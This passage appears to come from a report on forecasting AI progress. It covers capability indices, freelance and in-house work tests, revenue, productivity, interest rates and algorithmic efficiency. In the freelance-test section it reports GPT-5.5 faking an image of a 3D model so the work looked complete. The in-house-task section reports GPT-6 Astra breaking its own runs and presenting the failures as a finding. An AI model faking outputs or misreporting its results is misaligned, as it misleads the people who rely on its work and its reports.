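Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the growth rate by fitting two straight lines and estimating from the data where they met. They found one in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 of their units a year, a 1.95-fold increase. This was weak evidence on its own, because the procedure also found an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

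Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding test on four measures: the general index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from maths questions and an index built from WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the results up to a certain point. It checked the curves' predictions for the next six months, then added another result and repeated this. A very flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly, so this compares the curves more fairly than asking which one fits all the data best.

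On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. They started higher than the other models and then improved two to three times as fast. When Epoch AI updated the analysis in September 2026, the best reasoning models had been gaining 14 index points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

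The new line has predicted well so far. Epoch AI fitted it to record-setting models released up to June 2026, and it gave a value of about 166 for September. GPT-6 Astra came out that month and scored 166. Before that, the June record of 162.5 had stood until at least mid-August, which might have looked like a slowdown at the time.

But several curves that keep accelerating fit nearly as well as the two straight lines, so the data don't clearly favour either pattern. For forecasting, the choice between them matters more than the size of the past speed-up, because the two lines imply a one-off change followed by steady growth, while the curves imply that growth will keep getting faster.

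They also can't show that reasoning was the cause. Developers started using more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute at around the same time. And in the September update, Epoch AI counted every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so its comparison is close to a before-and-after one.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best, with no sign of acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained them for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and maths, where a program can check the answers. The study is therefore good evidence that scores started rising faster on work that a program can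 check, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of work.

### Are the units equal?

The claim that progress sped up from 6 points a year to 14 assumes that a point means the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" but says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units. If so, the apparent speed-up could come from the scale rather than from faster progress in AI.

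The index's units come from the assumed logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and from 50% to 88% as two. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well. Lewis concedes that replacing the curve for all benchmarks at once would change only the details. The more serious assumption is that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. Without it, the scores determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

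The time horizon shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Epoch AI's index closely tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so progress that is exponential on METR's scale has been a straight line on Epoch AI's since late 2024. Equal gains in hours of human work can't be equal gains in ability, as most people understand the word. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve. If every hour counted equally, that single update would have added more ability than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

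Lewis also suggests that the acceleration could instead reflect a change in the tests. Around 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. He finds that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. If the tests shifted towards the new models' strengths, the index would bend upwards even if broader ability grew at its old rate.

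METR's result may not be independent confirmation, because its tasks could have the same flaw. About a quarter of them are single software actions that take people seconds, and most of the rest take much longer. A long task is roughly a chain of short steps, so a small gain in reliability at each step greatly improves the chance of finishing the task. Raising the success rate of each step from 99% to 99.5% raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 61%. Steady improvement would therefore make scores rise faster once models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, which is about where Lewis finds the bend in METR's data.

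Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Steeper benchmarks are not a problem in themselves, since the formula uses the slope to correct for them. Old benchmarks may also look shallow because researchers mostly tested models that were too good for them. WeirdML doesn't settle the matter, because both explanations predict its straight line, given that developers didn't train for it and its tasks didn't change. Recalculating the index with only the older or only the newer benchmarks would test this more directly. Lewis didn't try it, and so little data would remain that even a real acceleration might disappear.

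His objection mostly doesn't apply to rankings. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, while GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model, scored 137.6 two months later. Their error ranges don't overlap, and stretching the scale can't reverse their order, although a different choice of tests might. The jump that came with reasoning models is therefore better established than the faster growth afterwards.

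Lags measured in months also don't depend on what a point represents, because they use only the order of models and their release dates. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. OpenAI had first passed that level in March, so Moonshot was about four months behind.

Comparing the index with its own past is still useful for predicting test scores. Epoch AI's trend reaches 170 at the start of 2027, and a model at that level should score about 88% on WeirdML. Anyone can check that prediction without defining ability. A steeper trend is a good reason to expect high scores sooner, but it doesn't show that AI is becoming more capable at twice the old rate.

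### No known value for human level

Nobody has established which index value would correspond to human-level AI, and the index has no maximum. If forecasters knew that value, they could estimate when the trend would reach it, and it would matter less that some points represent more progress than others.

Lewis points out that a single scale works for AI models because they resemble one another, but that people's strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern. If people took the same benchmarks, their scores would depend heavily on which tests went into the index, so there might be no single point on it that represented human ability.

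Performance at real jobs doesn't supply a threshold yet either. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Human level on those tasks is presumably higher than any score so far, but the result doesn't show how much higher.

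Ho and colleagues tried to make the scores more meaningful by converting them into time horizons. In late 2025 they extended their trend to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, which their formula converts to roughly 1,900 hours, close to a working year. That is easier to picture than a score of 4.4, but there is no agreed time horizon for human-level AI either.

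## What do paid work, revenue and economic statistics show?

Test scores lack a human standard, but forecasters can get one by comparing AI's output with work that somebody has already paid a person to do. They can also look for AI's effects on company revenue, hiring, productivity and interest rates. The more indirect the effect, the more other factors influence it.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) assembled 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. Each consists of a client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished product. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took over 100 hours.

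An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, and GPT-5 scored 1.7%. Manus succeeded mostly on cheap projects, and its successes were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many of the failures were crude. About 36% of the agents' submissions were incomplete, and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

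By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest automation rate, 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%, and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. The odds of success had risen 27-fold in about a year, from 1:39 to roughly 1:1.4. Another 27-fold rise would bring the automation rate to 95%.

The increase since 2025 reflects a more generous test setup as well as better models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reported 15.8% for Fable 5, gave agents much more to work with than the original test did. They had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The jump from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 is harder to attribute to the setup.

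In the same update, success rates on these projects did not fall as the human completion time rose. The models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's assumption that longer tasks are harder seems to hold for software but not for this mixture of work, so a 40-hour time horizon is weak evidence of whether an AI can do a 40-hour freelance job.

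The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The AI judge matched the human results on the older models it was calibrated on, but it gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. Automated scoring may overrate the newest models most, because they are best at producing work that looks right.

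Even a score of 100% wouldn't amount to human-level AI, because the index leaves out work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results. Those are large parts of most jobs. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelancers was shifting between kinds of work rather than simply shrinking, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have an interest in that finding, but it is what one would expect when AI can do some projects and not others.

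### One organisation's own tasks

Epoch AI tests models on its own work and holds them to a higher standard than a freelance client does. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Staff graded the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

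Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%. They warned against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Delegating may not save much time if someone has to catch mistakes like that.

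In the November round, no model met the employee standard on any task, as in the previous round. Hong reported an average of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's capability index. So models with similar index scores can differ in ways that matter a great deal at work.

The finding that no model passed any task understates what models can do. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing the tasks that models pass, the pass rate will stay near zero however good the models become, so a count of removed tasks would be a better indicator. The test is also small and covers one research organisation, so it is mainly useful for showing how models fail.

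### Revenue

Customers apply a looser standard than Epoch AI does. They pay for AI whenever it is worth more to them than it costs, even when a person has to fix the output.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, its current rate of sales scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. In September many outlets had reported $70 billion. Axios explained in October that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, while the lower one did not. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, the cloud company keeps part of the money, and the sale can be counted before or after that deduction. Comparing Anthropic's total with OpenAI's lower figure therefore exaggerates Anthropic's relative size. Comparing OpenAI's $70 billion with its own earlier revenue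 would show 40% growth that came only from the difference in accounting.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year before, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

A natural target for extrapolating revenue to human-level AI is the total pay of American employees, roughly $16 trillion a year, since AI that could do all their work might earn something comparable. Starting from $50 billion, revenue would have to grow 320-fold. It would get there in early 2032 if it tripled every year, and in early 2035 if it only doubled. Starting from $70 billion would bring the 2032 date forward by less than four months, so the accounting dispute matters much less than the growth rate. The growth rate can change, as the two flat months show.

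The $16 trillion target is the weakest part of the calculation. Competition could push the price of AI far below the wages of the people it replaces, so human-level AI might arrive with much less revenue than that. Prices do fall. Anthropic, for example, charges 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1. Revenue can also grow for years without any improvement in ability, as more firms start using the same models. Some models that forecast dates still use revenue as an anchor, and it is a useful check on benchmarks. A large rise in scores with no rise in revenue would suggest that the benchmarks were measuring the wrong thing.

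### Adoption, hiring and productivity

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. In a McKinsey survey in August, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

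Productivity figures show little effect from AI so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. Total output grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, but spending on data centres adds to output before anyone uses the AI in them. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November that this construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

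Suppose AI makes the 16% of employees who use it daily 10% more productive, and does nothing for anyone else. If all workers produce about the same amount, output per hour rises by 1.6%. Spread over three years, that adds about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

AI's economic effect may also stay small until models cross a threshold of reliability. Hong and colleagues suggest that the effect lags because a person still has to check and repair an output that meets 65% of the criteria. Once a model reliably meets all of them, a firm can hand over the whole task. Productivity growth could therefore look normal until late and then rise quickly, once firms have reorganised.

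Hiring plans may respond sooner. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, measured how closely each US public firm's share price moved with weekly worldwide use of AI agents, and treated firms with a stronger link as more exposed. A firm one standard deviation more exposed than another had 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower over nine. After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a tool for software agents, the six-month difference was 4.7%. The effect was mostly in jobs below senior level. Exposure to AI use in general had no clear effect.

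This comparison between firms can't show how total employment changed, since people one firm doesn't hire may find work at another. Share prices may also reflect other differences between firms, although mentions of AI in company filings and earnings calls supported the exposure measure. Still, the effect appears for agents and junior jobs, roughly where one would expect it from the ability tests.

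### Do interest rates contain a forecast?

Interest rates could in principle respond to AI that investors expect, whereas all the indicators so far respond to AI that already exists. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using interest rates to forecast transformative AI.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years would rather spend or even borrow today than save, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them then. People who expect AI to kill everyone in ten years also have little reason to save. If enough people hold either belief, there are fewer lenders and more borrowers, so real interest rates (rates after subtracting expected inflation) have to rise until people are willing to lend again. The yield on a 30-year bond reflects the rates investors expect over all thirty years, so it should rise well before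 the AI arrives.

A textbook formula for the real interest rate puts these forces together:

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ².

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ the annual probability of extinction, g the expected growth of consumption and σ the uncertainty about that growth. The number γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The last term is negative because people who are unsure about the future save more as a precaution.

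In an early version of the argument, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly wrong about it.

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect transformative AI soon, but they are compatible with investors giving it a one-in-ten chance. If ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and normal growth is 2%, the usual rate is 3%, ignoring uncertainty about growth and extinction. If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 10% after ten years, the 30-year rate would be about 8.3%. If they gave this a 50% chance, averaging the bond's value over the two futures would give a rate of 4.7%. With a 10% chance, the rate would be 3.3%. A 10% chance of extinction within the thirty years would add about 0.35 percentage points.

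Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. The argument predicts that yields will rise if investors think a new model brings transformative AI closer. Yields fell instead, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier. Andrews and Farboodi checked that no two or three releases accounted for the pattern and that other economic news didn't explain it.

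Taken at face value, their simplest model implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Either would be an odd effect for good news about AI to have. They discuss other explanations. The gains from AI may go to shareholders, leaving the people who buy safe bonds poorer, or to wealthy households that save much of what they earn. Investors may also expect faster growth to improve the government's finances, which makes its bonds safer. Yields rose around releases of models whose weights anyone can download, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which may mean that investors care about who will collect the profits.

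PIMCO, a large bond investor, also thinks AI could lower interest rates in the medium term while raising growth in the long term. This is a serious problem for the forecasting argument, because if progress towards transformative AI can push rates down, a low rate no longer indicates that investors think it is far away.

The size of the effect is also puzzling. Thirty permanent falls of a tenth of a percentage point would lower the yield by three points, yet the 30-year Treasury yield was higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022. Presumably the falls faded, or inflation, government borrowing and central bank policy outweighed them. These other influences make the level of rates hard to interpret, even for someone who knows how AI affects rates.

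Another objection is that few traders may have a considered view about transformative AI, and those who do would have trouble correcting the price. A bet that rates will rise could lose money for years before it pays off, and traders who make it because they expect extinction would not expect to live to collect. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on rates depends on the kind of growth AI brings. If AI leads to new products, such as treatments that add decades to people's lives, people might save more now to afford them, which would push rates down.

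### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in national statistics that growth was about to accelerate sharply and keep accelerating. In his model, this depends on how easily computers and software can replace labour and other inputs. If they can do so easily, firms use more and more computing as it gets cheaper, until nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, who reinvest it and so speed up growth. If they can't, the work that only people can do limits growth.

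He derived several signs that should appear as the singularity approaches. Productivity growth should speed up, capital should receive a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital. Capital should also grow faster than output, and wages should rise faster because the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in capital were both rising, but so slowly that extending the trends put the singularity many decades away.

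The figures for late 2026 are also mixed. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, the International Business Times reported. Nordhaus's model predicts such a fall, but productivity growth of 2.1% fails his most basic test. The falling labour share isn't strong evidence on its own, because a boom in the profits of chipmakers and other technology companies would lower it even if AI hadn't replaced anyone.

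### Which of these could give a warning?

Tests of real work are the best candidates for advance warning, because someone can run the Remote Labor Index or a set of staff tasks on a model as soon as it comes out, before any firm has reorganised around it. These tests can still miss models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. Revenue and job postings follow within months, so they might give some notice if progress is gradual.

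Productivity and Nordhaus's tests will probably only confirm what has already happened. Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that economists would need several years of data to be sure it had risen by one percentage point. Lifland and his colleagues think TED-AI could well arrive before 2028. If they are right, AI could surpass top experts before the effects of 2026's models show up in the statistics. Ordinary productivity growth is therefore weak evidence against early dates, though a forecaster who expects slow, steady automation over decades should take it more seriously.

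Interest rates would give the earliest warning of human-level AI if the theory worked, but economists disagree about whether they should rise or fall.

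## Does progress come from hardware or from ideas?

Test scores, revenue and the other indicators discussed so far show that AI has improved, but forecasters need some view of why before they can extend the trends. Developers can improve a model by training it with more computing power or by finding ways to get more out of the computing power they already have. If progress has come mostly from more computing power, a forecast should depend heavily on how many chips the industry can build and pay for. If it has come mostly from ideas, a forecast should depend less on chips and allow for more surprises.

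### Effective compute

To compare the two, researchers convert better methods into the compute they save. Suppose a new method reaches the same performance as the old one with a third of the arithmetic. Algorithmic efficiency has then tripled, and every training run achieves what used to take a run three times as large. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency,

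where efficiency equals 1 in some reference year.

If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15×. Because the factors multiply, researchers measure each factor's share of the growth using logarithms, which turn the product into a sum: ln 15 = ln 5 + ln 3, or 2.71 = 1.61 + 1.10. Ideas therefore account for 1.10/2.71, or 41%, of the growth. Their share would be 30% if efficiency grew 2× a year and 53% if it grew 6×.

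The growth rate of compute is fairly well established. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite growth of 4–5× a year since 2010, though they add that data on models trained since 2024 are scarce. Efficiency is much harder to measure because nobody observes it directly. Most estimates treat it as the improvement left after subtracting the effect of compute, so "ideas" can include anything from a new network design to cleaner data.

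Compute grows partly because chips get better and partly because companies buy more of them and run them for longer. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is an improvement of about 1.4× a year. If AI chips improve at that rate, a fivefold increase in compute requires spending to contribute the remaining 3.5×. Better chips would then supply about an eighth of the growth in effective compute, spending nearly half, and ideas the remaining two-fifths.

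The historical record also suggests that spending has mattered more than chips. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law gives a factor of eight over six years. Chips designed for AI probably improved faster than that, but even a 100-fold gain would leave a factor of 3,000 to explain. The growth in hardware therefore came mostly from spending, which companies can't multiply every year indefinitely.

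Falling costs are not a good measure of progress in ideas either. Hernandez and Brown describe a contest in which entrants cut the cost of training one image classifier from $2,323 to $12.60. This 184-fold reduction came from better methods, but also from better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the chips' capacity.

### Before language models

The finding that ideas matter about as much as hardware is older than modern AI. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected records of how quickly programs had improved and, where possible, subtracted the gains that faster computers alone would have produced.

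| Domain | Rate of progress | Contribution of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | About 50 Elo rating points a year over four decades in chess, and one stone (a Go handicap unit) a year over three decades in Go | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by 5.5 digits a year over two decades | Unclear, though computing power rose 10,000-fold |
| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
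| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 5–15% a year in recent competitions | None, since the competitions fix the hardware |
| Optimisation (mixed integer programming) | Speed roughly doubled every year for some methods | None, since the tests used the same hardware |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy, with faster recent progress on some vision tasks | Not estimated |

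Overall, Grace found that gains from better algorithms were 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, which makes them a third to a half of the total. She warned that these figures are probably optimistic, because people write about problems where progress has been fast, and qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than others.

Later work supports both the estimate and the warning. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers ran 2019 programs for logic puzzles on 1999 computers, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved about the same number of puzzles, so twenty years of ideas had helped about as much as twenty years of hardware. But the paper also cites a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, in which only 30–43% had improved faster than hardware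 on problems of moderate size, and many families had hardly improved at all.

Hernandez and Brown directly measured efficiency in image recognition, using AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, as the baseline. They trained a series of later networks, stopped each one when it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations it had used. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, while Moore's law gave an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

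Ideas contributed more than better chips but less than compute. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute in the largest experiments rose 7.5 million times from 2012 to 2018, by multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in compute by a 25-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, ideas account for only a fifth of that growth.

The estimated gain also depends on how it is measured. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) fitted a statistical model to many networks and found that efficiency doubled every nine months. It attributes part of the difference from Hernandez and Brown's estimate to AlexNet's accuracy being a low target, since the same improvements save more compute at higher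 targets. No efficiency figure can describe a new capability well, either. As OpenAI noted in its summary of Hernandez and Brown's work, the first system to do something may have cut the compute required from an impossible amount to one that was only high.

### Estimates for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated efficiency in language models from about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. They used each model's loss on standard texts, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. A scaling law relates the loss to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

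loss = A / N^α + B / D^β.

To account for progress, they replaced N with N × e^(at) and D with D × e^(bt), where t is time in years and a and b are rates of improvement. A model with the same N and D then has a lower loss if it came out later. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute doubles every ln 2/(a + b) years. They compared about 90 versions of this formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fitting. The best version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to about 14 months.

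People usually quote the growth in algorithmic efficiency as 3× a year. Over the whole period, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold and compute about ten million-fold, so ideas account for 38% of the combined growth on a log scale.

Newer models tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of date and size with any statistical method. The formula also assumes that every developer had equally good methods at any given date, which was never true. Parker Whitfill, an economist, has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

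Ho and colleagues made a second estimate in their 2025 paper on combining benchmarks. They looked at families of models that Meta had trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. Comparing models within a family shows how much the capability score rises with compute alone, and any further rise over time must come from better methods. On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit of ln(compute), while better methods raised it by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. The result depends on the family. One recipe gained less from compute, so more of the rise is attributed to better methods, which implies 20× a year. Estimates ranged from no improvement to 50×.

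*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, collects these estimates and others. His best guess is 10× a year for all of training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He acknowledges that the data are noisy. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. Extending that comparison over a year would imply that efficiency grows 5¹²-fold, or 244 million-fold.

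| Estimate | Subject | Growth in efficiency per year | Share of ideas if compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 25% |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image recognition | 2.5× | 37% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3× | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Many benchmarks | 6× | 53% |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All of training | 10× | 59% |

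The estimates vary widely, but in most of them ideas account for between a quarter and three-fifths of the growth. Taking logarithms narrows the spread, so even the extremes of Ho's interval, 2× and 50×, give shares of 30% and 71%.

### Taking the ideas out again

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had improved 10× a year, it would have risen a million-fold in that time, yet Ho observes that the two models' algorithms don't look that different. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated where such gains came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by removing individual improvements and retraining the model. The figures below are from a revised version of the paper.

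They began with a small modern transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They changed one component at a time, such as how the network keeps track of word order or the rule for updating its parameters, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

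They also trained an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can refer back to every earlier token directly. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to transformers, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for other innovations, including better data, raised the total to a factor of about 76. The 2024 study's figure of 22,000 is roughly 290 times larger.

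Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gains when they varied the amount of compute. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers, which lacked four improvements made since 2017, at a range of sizes. For each type they fitted the curve

loss = 1.9 + k × C^(−α),

where C is compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The scaling exponent α describes how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for retro ones and 0.067 for LSTMs.

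The first two exponents are almost equal, so the four improvements together provide about the same benefit at any scale. The LSTM's lower exponent means that it falls further behind as models grow. If a transformer's compute increases tenfold, an LSTM's compute must increase by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to match its loss. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9× at a fairly high loss to 29× at a lower one.

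The other change that mattered more at large scale was a new balance between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train larger models. With 100 times the compute, a developer following their formula would use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at about the same rate, which means roughly tenfold each for the same increase in compute. They trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of the new balance from the published formulas instead of training models to measure it.

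They extended these results to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360×. Moving from LSTMs to transformers contributed 352×, the rebalancing 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×. Measured in logarithms, the first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total. At a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, all algorithmic progress might amount to only 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law gives over ten years.

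The total is very uncertain. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and the extrapolation covers a more than 10,000-fold increase in compute. If the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485× to 35,860×, even with the measured advantage at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The 88% is a share of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The same two changes would make up 72% of the 22,000× in the 2024 study.

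The qualitative result is stronger, because the two changes accounted for most of the gains under every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, and their experiments show the transformer's growing advantage without any extrapolation. Scale may matter even more than they assumed. They counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a fixed twofold gain. But *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two papers in which this gain grows with compute, reaching 7× at 10²² operations in one and 20× at 10²⁰ in the other.

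This affects what "3× a year" means. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who build mixture-of-experts transformers every year with more and more compute but no new ideas. Their efficiency still grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the LSTM's disadvantage increases with compute, but it doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extends the LSTM trend is predicting that future models will be far better than LSTMs of the same size, which is little help in judging whether they will be better than today's models.

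### Dividing the credit when ideas need compute

When an idea's value depends on scale, the split of credit between hardware and ideas depends on which came first. Suppose a laboratory adopts a new design worth 5× at its current scale, then increases its compute 100-fold. With the exponents above, the design's advantage grows to about 30×, so effective compute has risen 3,000-fold in terms of the old design. If we value the idea at the time of its adoption, its share of the growth is ln 5/ln 3,000, or 20%. If the laboratory had scaled up first, the same design would have been worth 30× when adopted, and its share would be 42%. The total growth is the same either way, and there is no fact about which share is right, because about a fifth of the growth needed both the idea and the compute.

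Compute also helps researchers find ideas. They have to test a new method before a company risks an expensive training run on it, and small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. An idea could also fail in a small test but work in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

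Forethought adds that scale makes good ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by a huge margin at today's scale, so discovering it would have taken less skill. Growing budgets may therefore have caused part of the steady growth in efficiency.

### Would ideas stop if compute did?

Cunningham and colleagues set out what this means for forecasting models. The usual assumption is

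capability = A × T,

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Researchers measure capability and T, then divide to get A. If the assumption is wrong, so are predictions about what better algorithms could achieve with a fixed amount of compute. As an extreme alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two.

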